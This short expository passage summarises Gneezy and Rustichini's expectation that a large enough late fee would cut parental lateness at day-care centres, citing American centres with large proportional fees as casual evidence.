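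Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They point out that many American day-care centres announce a large late fee at the start of the year and charge it in proportion to the delay. Those centres seemed to have few late parents, though Gneezy and Rustichini based this only on casual observation.
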